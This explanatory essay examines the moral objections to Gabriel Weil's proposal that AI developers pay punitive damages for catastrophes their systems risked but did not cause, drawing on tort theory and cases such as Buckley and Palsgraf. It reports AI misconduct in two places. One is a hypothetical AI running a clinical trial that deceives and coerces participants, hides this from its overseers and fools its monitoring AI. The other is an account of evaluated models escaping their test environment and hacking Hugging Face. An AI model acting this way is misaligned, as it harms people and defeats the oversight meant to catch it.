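# Moral Objections to Punishing AI Developers for Risks That Never Materialized

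## The proposal to charge developers for a catastrophe that did not occur

Risk-based punitive damages are a proposed form of legal liability for companies that build advanced artificial intelligence (AI). If a company's AI system did limited harm in a way that could easily have ended in catastrophe, the company would pay for the harm, plus a further sum for the catastrophe it risked. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University in New York, published the idea in January 2024 and has argued for it since. The further sum is unusual because it would require civil courts, which routinely put a price on injuries, to put one on a disaster that did not happen.

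### What tort law can reach

A tort is a wrong, other than a breach of contract, that entitles the injured person to sue whoever is responsible. For example, a driver who runs a red light and breaks a cyclist's leg has committed a tort. The cyclist (the plaintiff), rather than a prosecutor, brings the case against the driver (the defendant), who pays if the cyclist wins.

The driver usually pays compensatory damages, which cover the plaintiff's losses, such as hospital bills and lost wages. The plaintiff usually has to prove negligence, a failure to take reasonable care. For a few activities, such as blasting with explosives, American courts instead apply strict liability, which makes whoever carries out the activity pay for the harm it causes, however careful they were. Courts have not yet settled which rule will apply to AI. In Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026),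 Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, thought strict liability unlikely under current law, at least if judges see AI as socially useful.

Courts sometimes award punitive damages on top of compensation, traditionally to punish and deter malicious or reckless conduct. Recklessness means consciously disregarding a substantial and unjustifiable risk, in a gross departure from how a law-abiding person would act. A driver who hits a cyclist after misjudging a traffic light owes only compensation. If the driver saw the cyclist and raced through anyway for a bet, he might also owe punitive damages, which the cyclist would ordinarily keep.

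Neither kind of award works against a large enough catastrophe. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, gives the example of an AI system that helps terrorists build a biological weapon. The losses could exceed the developer's assets and insurance coverage combined. The developer would then go bankrupt after paying a small fraction of the award, and punitive damages would only add to a debt that nobody could collect. If the attack were bad enough, there might be no working court to order an award at all. Weil calls such risks uninsurable.

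A developer's incentives can be distorted well before any catastrophe occurs. Weil observed in Noema that once the possible harm exceeds what a company has to lose, the company has no financial reason to care how much larger the harm gets. Suppose a hypothetical developer with $50 billion to lose runs a 0.2% chance of causing $1 trillion of harm. The expected harm, which is the probability of a harm multiplied by its size, is $2 billion. The developer's own expected loss is 0.2% of $50 billion, or $100 million, so it bears a twentieth of the risk it creates. A precaution that cost $500 million and removed the danger entirely would cost the developer more than it saved.

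### Weil's proposal

Since nobody can collect after the catastrophe, Weil wants to collect before it. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, proposed a form of punitive damages that would move the expected liability forward, out of the catastrophe and into smaller cases where the developer can still pay. (The paper now carries the title *Closing the AI Accountability Gap*, and the *Oregon Law Review* is due to publish it in 2027.)

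The process begins with a near miss, an event in which an AI system does limited harm, or none, in a way that suggests it could have caused a catastrophe. Weil's scheme requires some harm, because a person who has not been injured generally cannot sue. The injured people first sue and win compensation as usual. If the system failed in a way that suggests things could easily have gone much worse, the jury (or a judge sitting without one) then estimates how likely the deployment was to cause an uninsurable catastrophe, and how much harm such a catastrophe would have done on average. Multiplying the two gives the expected harm, and the defendant pays that amount as punitive damages.

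In the article on tort law as a centerpiece, Weil gives the example of a company that puts an AI system in charge of a clinical trial for a risky new drug. The system has difficulty recruiting participants honestly. Instead of reporting this to its human overseers, it deceives and coerces people into taking part and hides what it has done. It also fools a less capable but more trusted AI system that is supposed to monitor it. The drug makes the participants very ill, and they sue.

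The 100 participants who sue each suffered $100,000 of harm, so compensatory damages come to $10 million. The jury also finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2% chance of an uninsurable catastrophe, with average harm of $1 trillion. Punitive damages are therefore 0.2% of $1 trillion, or $2 billion. Each plaintiff receives $20 million of that, which is 200 times the loss he or she suffered. In all, the company pays $2.01 billion for a trial that did $10 million of damage.

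The 0.2% is the risk of a trillion dollars of harm from deploying a system that would deceive the people in charge of it, as the lawsuit showed this one would. It is not the risk from the drug itself, since no drug trial of 100 people could do that much harm. Such a system is misaligned, meaning that it was not doing what its operators wanted, and Weil reasons that it might have concealed this until it could do far more damage. It may have revealed its misalignment early because its goals were narrow or because it poorly understood its own situation. The people who deployed it probably could not have been confident beforehand that it would fail so mildly, so Weil argues that they should pay for the worse ways in which it might have failed.

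The number of victims does not affect the punitive total. If the system had injured ten people, they would have split the same $2 billion, receiving $200 million each. But the total rises in proportion to the probability the jury settles on. A jury that chose 0.02% would award $200 million, and one that chose 2% would award $20 billion. The example stipulates 0.2%, but a real jury would have no record of past AI catastrophes from which to estimate a rate.

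Weil grants that this is a formidable difficulty, but he replies that every programme for reducing AI risk rests on a similar estimate, if only implicitly. He adds that a jury at least makes its estimate after a system has failed in an informative way, whereas a regulator has to guess beforehand. The comparison seems fair but incomplete, because a regulator's bad guess makes a rule too strict or too lax for every company, while a jury's falls on a single company, which could be charged billions of dollars too much or too little.

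Weil acknowledges that existing law is also an obstacle. Punitive damages require malice or recklessness, which plaintiffs will seldom be able to prove when an AI system does the harm. Out of concern for due process (the constitutional guarantee of fair legal treatment), courts have also been reluctant to allow punitive damages that are a high multiple of compensation, though some precedents support it, and Weil's own example uses a multiple of 200. He would drop the requirement of malice or recklessness, so that a developer could owe punitive damages after ordinary negligence or, under strict liability, without any proof of carelessness. He believes state courts could make this change themselves, but he would prefer legislation, because developers change their behaviour when they expect to have to pay, and lawsuits may move too slowly to create that expectation.

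Besides the punitive award, the January 2024 paper proposes that courts treat training and deploying advanced AI as an abnormally dangerous activity, subject to strict liability. It also proposes that legislatures require liability insurance and divert part of the punitive damages into an AI safety fund. The fund would change who receives the money in the clinical trial example, but not how much the company pays. Weil was still presenting the main elements at Harvard two years later, and by then the insurance requirement rose with a model's potentially dangerous capabilities, according to the Berkman Klein Center's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk* (2026). *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short* (Weil, October 2026) again called for legal changes that would make AI companies answer for catastrophic risks.

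Some people who want AI companies to face lawsuits doubt that lawsuits can be relied on this heavily. Weil's clinical trial article was a reply to Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung, who had argued in Lawfare, a legal affairs publication, that tort law has an important but subsidiary role, and that they would probably choose administrative regulation if forced to choose. Weil himself says the scheme works badly if near misses are rare. A developer that expects its system either to behave well or to fail catastrophically has little to fear from an award that only a small failure can trigger.

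The charge is still only a proposal, and no court is known to have based the size of an award on an AI catastrophe that did not occur. But the question has become more pressing because the White House now favours lawsuits over new rules as the way to keep AI safe. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* that experts doubt whether American law covers AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) when they go rogue.

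### The Hugging Face incident

A possible near miss occurred in July 2026, when models that OpenAI was evaluating broke out of their testing environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Fortune (2026) dated the attack from 9 to 13 July. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, Hugging Face reported unauthorised access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, but no evidence of tampering with its public models. It had determined that an autonomous AI agent carried out the whole intrusion, but did not know whose agent it was. Five days later, OpenAI announced that the models were its own, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

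It is debatable whether this was a near miss in Weil's sense. Kahn and Forlini (2026) treated it as one in their headline, *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident was a warning shot*. Porcaro (2026), in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way*, called the reported data loss fairly benign, since the models had taken the answers to a test of hacking skill, but thought it easy to imagine something worse. He also cited a Reuters report that OpenAI did not realise it was responsible until nearly a week after the breach. An incident in which models attack real systems for days without their developer noticing is at least the kind of case Weil has in mind.

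But most of the roughly 17,600 actions the models took failed, Fortune reported, and Hugging Face caught and contained the intrusion itself. The theft of test answers is far from a catastrophe that no insurer could cover. The cause matters too. The Next Web's *Hugging Face is billing OpenAI $100mn for hacking it* distinguishes a machine that escaped on its own, which would be a new problem for the whole field, from an engineer's misconfiguration of the test environment, which would be one company's mistake. Under Weil's scheme, a jury would have to decide how much of this bears on the probability of catastrophe, and then put a number on that probability.

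Hugging Face did not sue, so no jury has had to decide the question. The company had reported the intrusion to law enforcement before it knew who was responsible. Once it knew, its chief executive, Clement Delangue, told reporters that the company strongly believed there was "no malicious intent" on OpenAI's part. If he was right, existing doctrine would have allowed punitive damages only on proof of recklessness. Hugging Face did publicly ask OpenAI for $100 million, and Delangue wanted computing power to build defences, but no court was involved. Axios reported that by mid-August more than a dozen state attorneys general had asked OpenAI to preserve documents about the incident.

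A third party, the nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, filed a complaint against OpenAI in San Francisco dated 29 September 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026), the group alleges that OpenAI violated California's computer crime law, relying on a state provision, in effect since January, that prevents a defendant from arguing that its AI caused the harm autonomously. OpenAI calls the suit completely without merit. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*, described a request for an order about future conduct, which differs from asking a court to put a price on the catastrophe the agents might have caused.

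### What damages are for

Suppose Hugging Face had sued and a jury had settled on a probability. Whether the court should make the award would still depend on what one thinks damages and punishment are for, and people who disagree about Weil's charge often already disagree about that.

Corrective justice is the view that private law exists to make a wrongdoer repair the wrong done to a particular victim. The defendant's duty to pay and the plaintiff's right to be paid both come from what the defendant did to the plaintiff. In the clinical trial, this explains the $100,000 that each participant gets, but the $20 million is harder to explain.

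Retributivism is the view that punishment is justified only if the wrongdoer deserves it, and only in proportion to what they deserve, whatever good effects it might have on other people's behaviour. A retributivist will therefore want to know what the developer knew and chose, and will be uneasy about a punitive award that requires no malice or recklessness.

Deterrence theory justifies legal sanctions by the future harm they prevent. An award is the right size if it leads companies to take the precautions worth taking, and who receives the money is secondary. Weil relies mainly on deterrence, arguing that AI developers create risks for other people and will take too little care until they have to pay for those risks.

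The moral objections come mostly from the other two theories. Critics can argue that a catastrophe that never happened wronged nobody, and that a hundred trial participants have no special claim to money for a danger everyone faced. Luck decides which developers have a near miss and pay, and which take the same risks and pay nothing. The developer may have had no warning that such a charge existed, and it may have run no greater risk than its competitors did. It is also a company, and some philosophers doubt that companies can deserve punishment. The criminal law counts against several of these objections, because it punishes attempted murder and drunk driving even when nobody gets hurt.

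## The deterrence argument, and whether the charge is a price or a punishment

The economic case for Weil's charge rests on the claim that a developer will take too much risk unless the amount it expects to pay equals the harm it expects to cause. The developer with $50 billion to lose expected to pay only $100 million for $2 billion of expected harm, so it would go ahead with a deployment that earned it $1 billion. The Future of Life Institute (2026), a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of AI, makes a similar argument for a model bill, saying that strict liability would give developers a powerful incentive to make their models safe before release.

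### Defendants who cannot pay

Lawyers call a defendant "judgment proof" if it cannot pay what a court orders. In *The Judgment Proof Problem*, Shavell (1986) worked out what such a defendant will do, using the example of an electric utility with $100 million in assets and plans for a nuclear plant that could cause billions in losses. The utility may build the plant when it should not, and may then spend too little on safety.

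Insurance does not reliably solve this. In another of Shavell's examples, a man with $30,000 considers buying $100,000 of liability cover. Seven-tenths of his premium would pay for losses he would never have had to bear, so he may sensibly buy none. A law could force him to buy it, but insurers also limit how much they will cover. In Filan's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024), a podcast interview, Weil said that liability policies tend to have a maximum of around $10 billion. He would start by treating larger harms as uninsurable, and would raise that threshold for any developer that managed to buy a larger policy.

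Shavell found the problem milder under negligence than under strict liability, because a defendant that takes proper care owes nothing under negligence. Ramakrishnan (2026), in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, applies the point to a developer with less than $1 trillion in assets. The developer can release a model in a way that carries a 1% chance of $1 trillion of damage, or in a more profitable way that carries a 1% chance of $5 trillion. Under strict liability, either disaster would bankrupt it, so it has no reason to give up the extra profit. Under negligence, a jury might find that the developer had been careful if it chose the safer release, and the company would then survive.

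But this ranking depends on Shavell's model treating care as effort rather than spending. A later article, *On the Judgment Proof Problem*, found that strict liability produces more care than negligence when care costs money. Making AI safer takes paid staff and computing power, so Shavell's ranking may not hold for it. Under either rule, a company with $50 billion cannot pay $1 trillion in damages.

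### How large the award would have to be

Weil's solution adapts an older argument about defendants who escape liability. In *Punitive Damages*, Polinsky and Shavell (1998) argued that, for the purpose of deterrence, courts should ordinarily award punitive damages if, and only if, the injurer might well have escaped paying. Suppose a factory does $1 million of harm each time it dumps waste, and its victims can identify it one time in four. If it pays only compensation, it expects to pay $250,000 each time it dumps. If it pays $4 million whenever its victims identify it, it expects to pay $1 million, which equals the harm. The right total is the harm divided by the chance that the factory has to pay.

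A developer that causes an uninsurable catastrophe escapes most of the bill every time, so no multiple of that bill will help. The payment has to come from a different event, the near miss. Let p be the chance that a deployment causes a catastrophe, H the size of the catastrophe, and q the chance that the same risk shows itself in a smaller case on which somebody can sue. If the court awards D in that smaller case, the developer expects to pay q times D. The expected harm is p times H. Setting the two equal gives

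qD = pH, and so D = pH/q.

In Weil's clinical trial example, p is 0.2% and H is $1 trillion, so pH is $2 billion. If q is 10%, D is $20 billion. The $2 billion award in the example would be enough only if the near miss was certain to happen. With q at 10%, an award of $2 billion makes the developer expect to pay $200 million, a tenth of the expected harm. (Strictly, the developer would also lose its own assets in a catastrophe. A company with $50 billion already expects to lose $100 million that way, which would bring the right award down to $19 billion.)

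Weil has published a formula of his own, in a post called *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*. Each plaintiff would receive punitive damages of

S = N × (CP/CT) × (EP/EA).

N is the expected uninsurable harm, or pH. CP is the plaintiff's compensatory damages, and CT is the total payable harm that the developer's conduct was expected to cause. EP measures how much precautions against this plaintiff's injury would also have reduced the uninsurable risk, and EA is the average of that measure across all payable harms. The trial participants all suffered the same injury, so EP/EA can be set to 1.

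If the trial had a 10% chance of going wrong, its expected injuries were $1 million, a tenth of the $10 million that occurred. Each participant's $100,000 is a tenth of that $1 million, so each would receive a tenth of $2 billion, and the hundred of them would receive $20 billion. The formula therefore agrees with pH/q. But Weil also suggests that a jury could estimate CT from the harm the system has actually done, which is $10 million. Each participant would then receive a hundredth of $2 billion, and the total would fall back to $2 billion regardless of q.

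Dividing by q also affects the developer's incentives. If a developer halves the chance of small, visible failures without making a catastrophe any less likely, the award under pH/q doubles and its expected liability stays the same. Under a flat award of pH, its expected liability halves. In a discussion of *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil conceded that liability could lead companies to eliminate warning shots without much reducing the catastrophic risk. He wants the formula to give heavy weight to EP for this reason, but leaving out q would make the problem worse.

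Dividing by q does not fully work when near misses are too rare. If q were 1%, the award would be $200 billion, and a developer with $50 billion would be judgment proof again. For that developer and that risk, q has to be at least 4% for the scheme to work fully.

A jury would have to estimate all these numbers as they stood when the developer deployed the system, and it would often get them wrong. Weil told Filan that juries can be inaccurate as long as they do not lean consistently one way, because developers would still expect to pay for the expected harm. That may be right in theory, but the evidence that companies respond to punitive damages is not encouraging. *The Social Costs of Punitive Damages Against Corporations* (1998) compared American states with and without punitive damages on accident rates, chemical spills, medical malpractice injuries and other measures, and found no significant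 deterrent effect. Courts did not set those awards by anything like Weil's formula, so the finding does not refute him, but it makes it harder to assume that a large and unpredictable award will make developers as cautious as the formula is meant to make them.

### A price or a sanction

Cooter (1984), in *Prices and Sanctions*, distinguished a price, which people pay for doing something the law permits, from a sanction, which the law imposes for doing what it forbids. A parking meter charges a price, but a fine for blocking the doors of a fire station is a sanction, and paying it does not buy the right to park there. Calabresi and Melamed (1972), in *Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability*, had earlier described something close to a price in private law, a "liability rule" that lets one person destroy what belongs to another if he pays a value that someone else sets.

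According to a summary of Cooter's article on the website Living Economics, a sanction makes a person's costs jump when they enter the forbidden zone, while a price involves no such jump. Most people obey a reasonable standard backed by a reasonable sanction, so lawmakers who use sanctions need above all to choose the right standard, while those who use prices need to set the right amount.

On this test, pH/q is a price, because it rises in proportion to the risk and never jumps. A developer that expects to earn more than pH can deploy its system, pay the charge if there is a near miss, and still have done what the economic argument recommends. Weil defends strict liability in these terms, writing that, properly applied, it would discourage innovation only when the risks exceed the expected benefits. Someone who thought it simply wrong to take a 0.2% chance of a trillion-dollar catastrophe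 would want a sanction large enough to stop the deployment, however profitable it was.

If the charge is a price, objections about whether developers deserve it no longer apply, just as drivers owe a parking fee whether or not they deserve to pay it. But the charge would then not be a punishment, and "punitive" would describe only the legal device that courts use to collect it. Treating the charge as a price also raises the question of whether a lawsuit is a good way to collect it.

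Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, objects that Weil's use of punitive damages has no precedent, may violate due process and would require a major change across tort law. He also doubts that courts will easily find smaller harms that go along with uninsurable risks, and expects their estimates to be erratic and to miss much of the available information. He argues that the resulting signal to developers would be so noisy that they might consider it less risky to invest in good lawyers than in safety.

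Trout would have the government charge each developer a compulsory, risk-based fee for every large training run. The government would estimate the risk by surveying experts, including the developers, and would reward answers that turn out to be more common than the respondents predicted, a method designed to encourage honesty. He recommends spending the proceeds on safety research. Trout accepts that his fee can also be seen as a Pigouvian tax, which makes people pay for the harm their activity does to others.

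Suppose ten developers each ran the risk in Weil's example, with q at 10%. Under a fee like Trout's, each would pay $2 billion in advance. Under pH/q, on average one would pay $20 billion and the other nine nothing. The expected revenue is the same, so if the charge is only a price, the fee seems a more natural way to collect it. Weil answers that a tax works for carbon dioxide because the harm from a ton of it is fairly well known, whereas it is hard to say how much a particular decision by an AI company adds to the risk. A jury at least has a failed system to examine. That helps in estimating the price, but it doesn't turn the price into a punishment.

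### Punishment without culpability

If the charge is a punishment, the developer must have done something to deserve it. American law already requires malice or recklessness, the threshold that Weil would remove. Under strict liability, a developer that took every reasonable precaution and had no way of knowing about the flaw could owe $20 billion in punitive damages. A retributivist cannot accept that, because the developer did nothing that deserves punishment.

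Weil argues that his reform serves the purpose of punitive damages, which he takes to be making up for the weak deterrence that compensation provides. Law and economics scholars have long said that the malice-or-recklessness requirement fits this purpose badly, and Polinsky and Shavell discussed the tension between deterrence and the law's emphasis on how reprehensible the defendant was. But according to Sharkey (2013), in *Economic Analysis of Punitive Damages*, the US Supreme Court has all but rejected economic deterrence and increasingly stresses retribution. She adds that state courts and legislatures keep some freedom to pursue deterrence, because punitive damages are a matter of state law. A state could therefore adopt Weil's reform, but it would be taking a side in a dispute about what punitive damages are for.

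The legal scholar Dan Markel took the other side in *Retributive Damages* (2009), proposing an award that would serve the public's interest in retributive justice, as an intermediate sanction independent of other civil remedies and criminal penalties. In a companion article, *How Should Punitive Damages Work?*, he explained how it would work alongside separate damages that make defendants bear the costs they create. Weil's charge belongs with those separate damages. *Resilience, Retribution, and Punitive Damages* makes a similar distinction, arguing that juries should not consider deterrence at all when they set a retributive award. By contrast, pH/q includes only what deterrence requires and has no term for what the developer knew or intended.

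Some scholars would keep both kinds of award out of private lawsuits. Krauss (2010), in *"Retributive Damages" and the Death of Private Ordering*, objected that Markel's proposal pollutes tort law with public punishment. He thought punitive damages were legitimate only when they closed gaps in ordinary tort remedies, such as compensation for moral offences. He would presumably also object to a charge for a danger to the whole public.

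Ramakrishnan suggests that the existing threshold may reach more AI cases than Weil supposes. He argues that when a model malfunctions egregiously, one can strongly infer that the developer either missed a precaution that would have detected a highly significant risk, or knew of the risk and released the model anyway. If the plaintiff proves that the developer knew, punitive damages might well be warranted. He adds that a developer would invite punitive damages if it defended releasing a dangerous model by saying it had been unable to make the model less dangerous.

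A jury could reasonably decide either way on whether a 0.2% chance of catastrophe counts as a highly significant risk, because the probability is small but the stakes are enormous. Knowing that advanced AI in general might be catastrophic, as many people in the industry believe, is also different from knowing that a particular model might be.

Basing punishment on what a developer knew also gives developers a reason not to look for risks. Ramakrishnan notes that a company's safety testing may help show that it took care, but also creates a record of what it knew, which exposes it to punitive damages. Weil's version should weaken this incentive, though probably not remove it. He would have the jury use the risk a reasonable person would have estimated from the information the developer had or should have had, so a developer could not lower the award simply by not looking.

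A legislature could split the charge by making every developer responsible for a near miss pay pH/q, calling that payment a price, and punishing only those that knew what they were risking. This would answer the complaint about punishing the innocent, but the price could still be as high as $20 billion, and the label might matter little to a developer that had done nothing wrong.

### Using one developer to deter the rest

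Critics of deterrence have long objected that it violates a principle, usually traced to Immanuel Kant, that nobody may treat a person merely as a tool for other people's benefit. They argue that when a court sets a penalty by its effect on future behaviour, it uses the defendant to make others behave better. The standard illustration is an official who frames an innocent man to discourage a crime wave. If deterrence were all that mattered, the official would be right to do it as long as nobody found out.

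Some scholars favour making plaintiffs prove a company's fault because the search for evidence exposes dangerous practices to the public. Ramakrishnan replies that it is arguably wrong to make an injured person with a good claim bear extra costs for the greater good. He distinguishes this from refusing someone compensation to avoid harming other people, because it forces the injured person to serve others.

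The developer's critics can use the same distinction to reply. A court that makes a developer bear the cost of its own activity has not conscripted it. Unlike the framed man, who did nothing, the developer chose to deploy the system. If the rule was public beforehand, the developer could have avoided the charge by waiting or by making the system safer. And the formula bases the award on the risk this developer took, rather than on the amount that would most frighten its competitors.

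This seems a good answer to the accusation of scapegoating, but it justifies the division by q less well. The developer in the example would pay $20 billion for a deployment with $2 billion of expected harm, and the extra $18 billion is added because the developer would probably have paid nothing. Defenders of the larger payment have to say the gamble was fair when the developer entered it, even if the result looks harsh afterwards.

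The reply also assumes that the developer ought to bear the cost of the risk, but deterrence theory does not show that the developer is morally obliged to bear it. Trout places liability on developers largely because they can avoid the harm most cheaply. If the public could avoid it more cheaply, the same reasoning would favour leaving the cost with the public. An economist can support Weil's charge without thinking that the developer has wronged anyone, just as one can support a carbon tax without thinking it wrong to drive to work. The claim that the developer had no right to gamble with other people's lives needs a separate moral argument.

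## The corrective-justice objection that there is no wrong without an injury

Most theorists who think of tort law as dealing with wrongs that one person does to another have concluded that it does not cover risks that cause no harm, so on their view it does not supply that moral argument. They would object to Weil's charge roughly as follows. A tort claim joins one wrongdoer to one victim, who can claim only repair of the wrong that the wrongdoer did to him or her. A catastrophe that never happened has no victims, so nobody can claim anything for it, and the developer owes only for the harm it actually did.

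A deterrence theorist would reject the restriction to repair.

### Why a tort needs someone who suffers it

Ernest Weinrib, a legal philosopher at the University of Toronto, gave the best-known defence of that restriction. He started from the fact that the defendant's money goes to the plaintiff. Deterrence gives the state a reason to take money from a careless driver, but the state could then keep it. The injured cyclist's hospital bills give a reason to pay the cyclist, but the money could come from taxes. Weinrib argued that only a single reason that applies to both can explain why this driver pays this cyclist, and that the reason is the injury the driver did to the cyclist.

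He called this relation correlativity. The wrong the driver did and the wrong the cyclist suffered are a single wrong, much as a sale and a purchase are a single transaction. Scheuerman (2013), in *Against Liability for Private Risk-Exposure*, quotes his remark that doing and suffering harm form "a single unbroken process", so that conduct from which nobody suffers falls outside tort law. Jules Coleman, another theorist of corrective justice, similarly held that the duty to repair arises from an act's wrongful consequences rather than from the act itself. A developer that deployed a dangerous system without injuring anyone may have behaved badly, but on this view it has nothing to repair.

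The American tort scholars John Goldberg and Benjamin Zipursky reach the same result through what they call civil recourse theory. They begin with the victim's entitlement to go to court and demand satisfaction from the wrongdoer, rather than with the wrongdoer's duty to make repair, as Weinrib does. Like Weinrib's duty, this entitlement requires a victim. According to a review of their book *Recognizing Wrongs* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, they hold that every tort involves one person injuring another or failing to prevent another's injury.

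Goldberg and Zipursky (2002), in *Unrealized Torts*, applied the theory to people who face a heightened risk of an illness they do not yet have. They argued that "there are no inchoate torts", meaning that tort law has no equivalent of unfinished crimes such as attempted murder. They also denied that the risk itself could count as the injury. In their view, negligence law imposes duties to take care not to injure people, not duties to avoid creating risks. A driver owes a pedestrian a duty not to injure her through carelessness, and a careless driver who misses her, even if only by luck, has not injured her.

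Goldberg and Zipursky add that the absence of inchoate torts is hard to explain if tort law exists to deter. Someone who wanted to deter careless driving would make careless drivers pay whether or not they hit anyone. This is good evidence about what tort law has been, but it has less force against Weil, who knows he is asking courts to do something new. To answer him, the theorists need to show that tort law ought to stay as it is. Adar and Perry (2022), in *Negligence Without Harm*, think it should change, because exposing someone to an unreasonable risk already wrongs that person.

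### Asbestos and cigarettes

American courts have mostly followed the rule that these theories defend, even for serious risks. In *Metro-North Commuter Railroad Co. v. Buckley* (1997), the US Supreme Court considered the case of Michael Buckley, a railroad pipefitter who had removed insulation from pipes for about an hour each working day over three years, often covering himself with asbestos dust. One of his experts estimated that this had added 1% to 5% to his risk of dying from cancer or another asbestos-related disease, and the other estimated 1% to 3%. His employer conceded negligence, but his checkups had found no disease.

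Buckley sued for emotional distress and for the cost of extra checkups, which he put at $950 a year for 36 years. The Court held that he could not recover for distress unless he showed symptoms of a disease. It also refused him a lump sum for the checkups, but left open whether a narrower remedy might be available.

The Court relied on practical concerns rather than Weinrib's reasoning. It worried that judges and juries would struggle to tell serious claims from trivial ones, and it cited an estimate that 21 million Americans had been exposed to asbestos at work. If all of them could sue at once, there might be less money for those who later fell ill. The checkups Buckley wanted would have cost $34,200 in total, while people injured by asbestos were settling with one group of manufacturers for an average of about $12,500. The Court even accepted that Buckley had "suffered wrong at the hands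 of a negligent employer", whereas on Goldberg and Zipursky's view he had not yet suffered a completed legal wrong. The decision therefore supports their rule more than their reasons for it.

The Court's reasons apply only partly to near misses. Weil would let only injured people sue, so his scheme would not bring in millions of plaintiffs. But the Court also feared "unlimited and unpredictable liability", and a jury's estimate of the chance of an unprecedented catastrophe could produce such liability.

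Patricia Lowe, who had smoked the equivalent of a pack a day for more than five years, sued five tobacco companies on behalf of herself and about 400,000 other people in Oregon. She alleged that the companies' negligence had significantly raised her risk of lung cancer, but did not claim to be ill. She asked for less than Buckley had; she wanted the companies to pay for regular scans and help with quitting. In *Lowe v. Philip Morris USA, Inc.* (2008), the Oregon Supreme Court rejected the claim, holding that a threat of future physical harm is not enough for a negligence case, even when it makes medical monitoring necessary.

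The Oregon judges relied on their own precedents and acknowledged good arguments on both sides. Courts in New Jersey, Utah and California had allowed claims for medical monitoring, while those in Michigan and Kentucky had refused them. The West Virginia Supreme Court of Appeals allows such a claim if the plaintiff proves, among other things, significant exposure to a hazardous substance and an increased risk of a serious disease. Geiger (2010) reported in *MA Recognizes Medical Monitoring Based on Exposure to Cigarette Smoke* that the highest court in Massachusetts allowed a claim where smoking had caused bodily changes short of disease.

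These decisions look like exceptions to the rule that there is no tort without an injury. Goldberg and Zipursky reply that monitoring is closer to an injunction than to compensation for an injury, because the court orders the defendant to fund something that will protect the plaintiff before the harm arrives. That description seems reasonable for a lung cancer scan. By the same reasoning, a court might order an AI developer to repair or withdraw a dangerous system without deciding that the danger had already injured anyone. It would be much harder to describe $20 million for a clinical trial participant as protection against a future catastrophe.

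### Scheuerman's argument that risk is not harm

In an article about Toyota owners who sued because their cars might suddenly accelerate, although the cars never had, Scheuerman argues that being put at risk is not itself an injury. If it were, the objection could be avoided, because everyone a developer endangers would have been injured. She holds that harming someone means setting back one of their interests, such as their interest in staying healthy. A driver whose car never accelerates out of control is as healthy as she would have been in a safe one.

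The legal philosopher Claire Finkelstein disagrees, and gives the example of an airline that neglects its planes. An engine fails during a flight, and the passengers learn of it only after they land. Finkelstein thinks the airline has harmed them, because they are worse off than people who flew in a sound plane. Scheuerman replies that their bodies are unharmed and the danger has passed. If they are upset, that may be a harm, but some may simply feel relieved.

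She also borrows an argument from Stephen Perry, who holds that a probability of injury usually reflects what we do not know about causes. If we knew everything about a particular car, we would know whether its defect was going to kill its driver. The driver will suffer an ordinary injury if it does and nothing if it does not. Perry finds it implausible that other people's ignorance could be a separate loss to the driver.

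Perry's argument works well against compensating people for a risk as if it were a loss. Everyone at a trial over a near miss knows that the catastrophe did not happen, but the developer did not know that when it deployed the system. Whether it should have deployed it depends on what it knew then. The argument therefore shows only that people who were unharmed have no loss to claim for, not that the gamble was acceptable.

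Scheuerman also takes an economic argument from Frank Easterbrook, a federal judge. Suppose a manufacturer sells 1,000 widgets, and ten of them fail and do $50,000 of damage each. If it compensates the ten injured buyers, it pays $500,000, which equals the total harm. If the other 990 buyers can also collect $500 each for the risk they ran, it pays another $495,000, or almost twice the total harm altogether.

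Easterbrook's arithmetic does not apply to Weil's charge, because it depends on injured people being able to collect damages, and most could not after an uninsurable catastrophe. Scheuerman limits her conclusion to "private" risks, such as those from cars, which individuals can largely weigh and control for themselves, and sets aside "public" risks such as nuclear meltdown. An AI catastrophe is clearly a public risk. But her point about harm still applies, because someone whom a meltdown might have killed is no more injured than someone whose Toyota might have accelerated.

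### When the plaintiff has an injury

Buckley and Lowe had no physical injury, but the participants in Weil's clinical trial are very ill. Goldberg and Zipursky would agree that the tort against these participants is complete and that they have a right to sue. The dispute is over whether a court that makes the company pay for their illness may also add a far larger sum for a different harm that might have happened but did not.

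Courts sometimes compensate injured people for further harm that has not happened. The Oregon Supreme Court noted that if Lowe had suffered a physical injury, she could have sought damages for her increased risk of cancer and her fear of it, as the tobacco companies conceded. A concurring judge cited a case in which a cash register fell on a woman's head and her damages included a sum for her future susceptibility to meningitis. In *Norfolk v. Ayers* (2003), the US Supreme Court allowed railroad workers with asbestosis, a lung disease caused by asbestos, to recover for their fear of cancer. The US Department of Justice had argued in a brief that they should get nothing for this fear because none of them had cancer.

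So tort law does sometimes put a price on a harm that did not occur, but in each of these cases the plaintiff collected for their own danger or fear. Suppose the catastrophe in Weil's example would have harmed the world's roughly eight billion people equally. The expected harm was $2 billion, so each person's share was about 25 cents. On that basis, a trial participant could add 25 cents to her $100,000, and perhaps something for fright. Weil would add $20 million, nearly all of it for danger to other people.

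An injured plaintiff cannot rely on a wrong to somebody else. The classic authority is *Palsgraf v. Long Island Railroad* (1928). Railroad guards pushed a man onto a moving train and knocked a package out of his hands. The package contained fireworks, which exploded, and some scales fell on and injured Helen Palsgraf, who was standing well away from him on the platform. Judge Benjamin Cardozo held that any carelessness was a wrong to the man with the package, and that Palsgraf had to show a wrong to herself.

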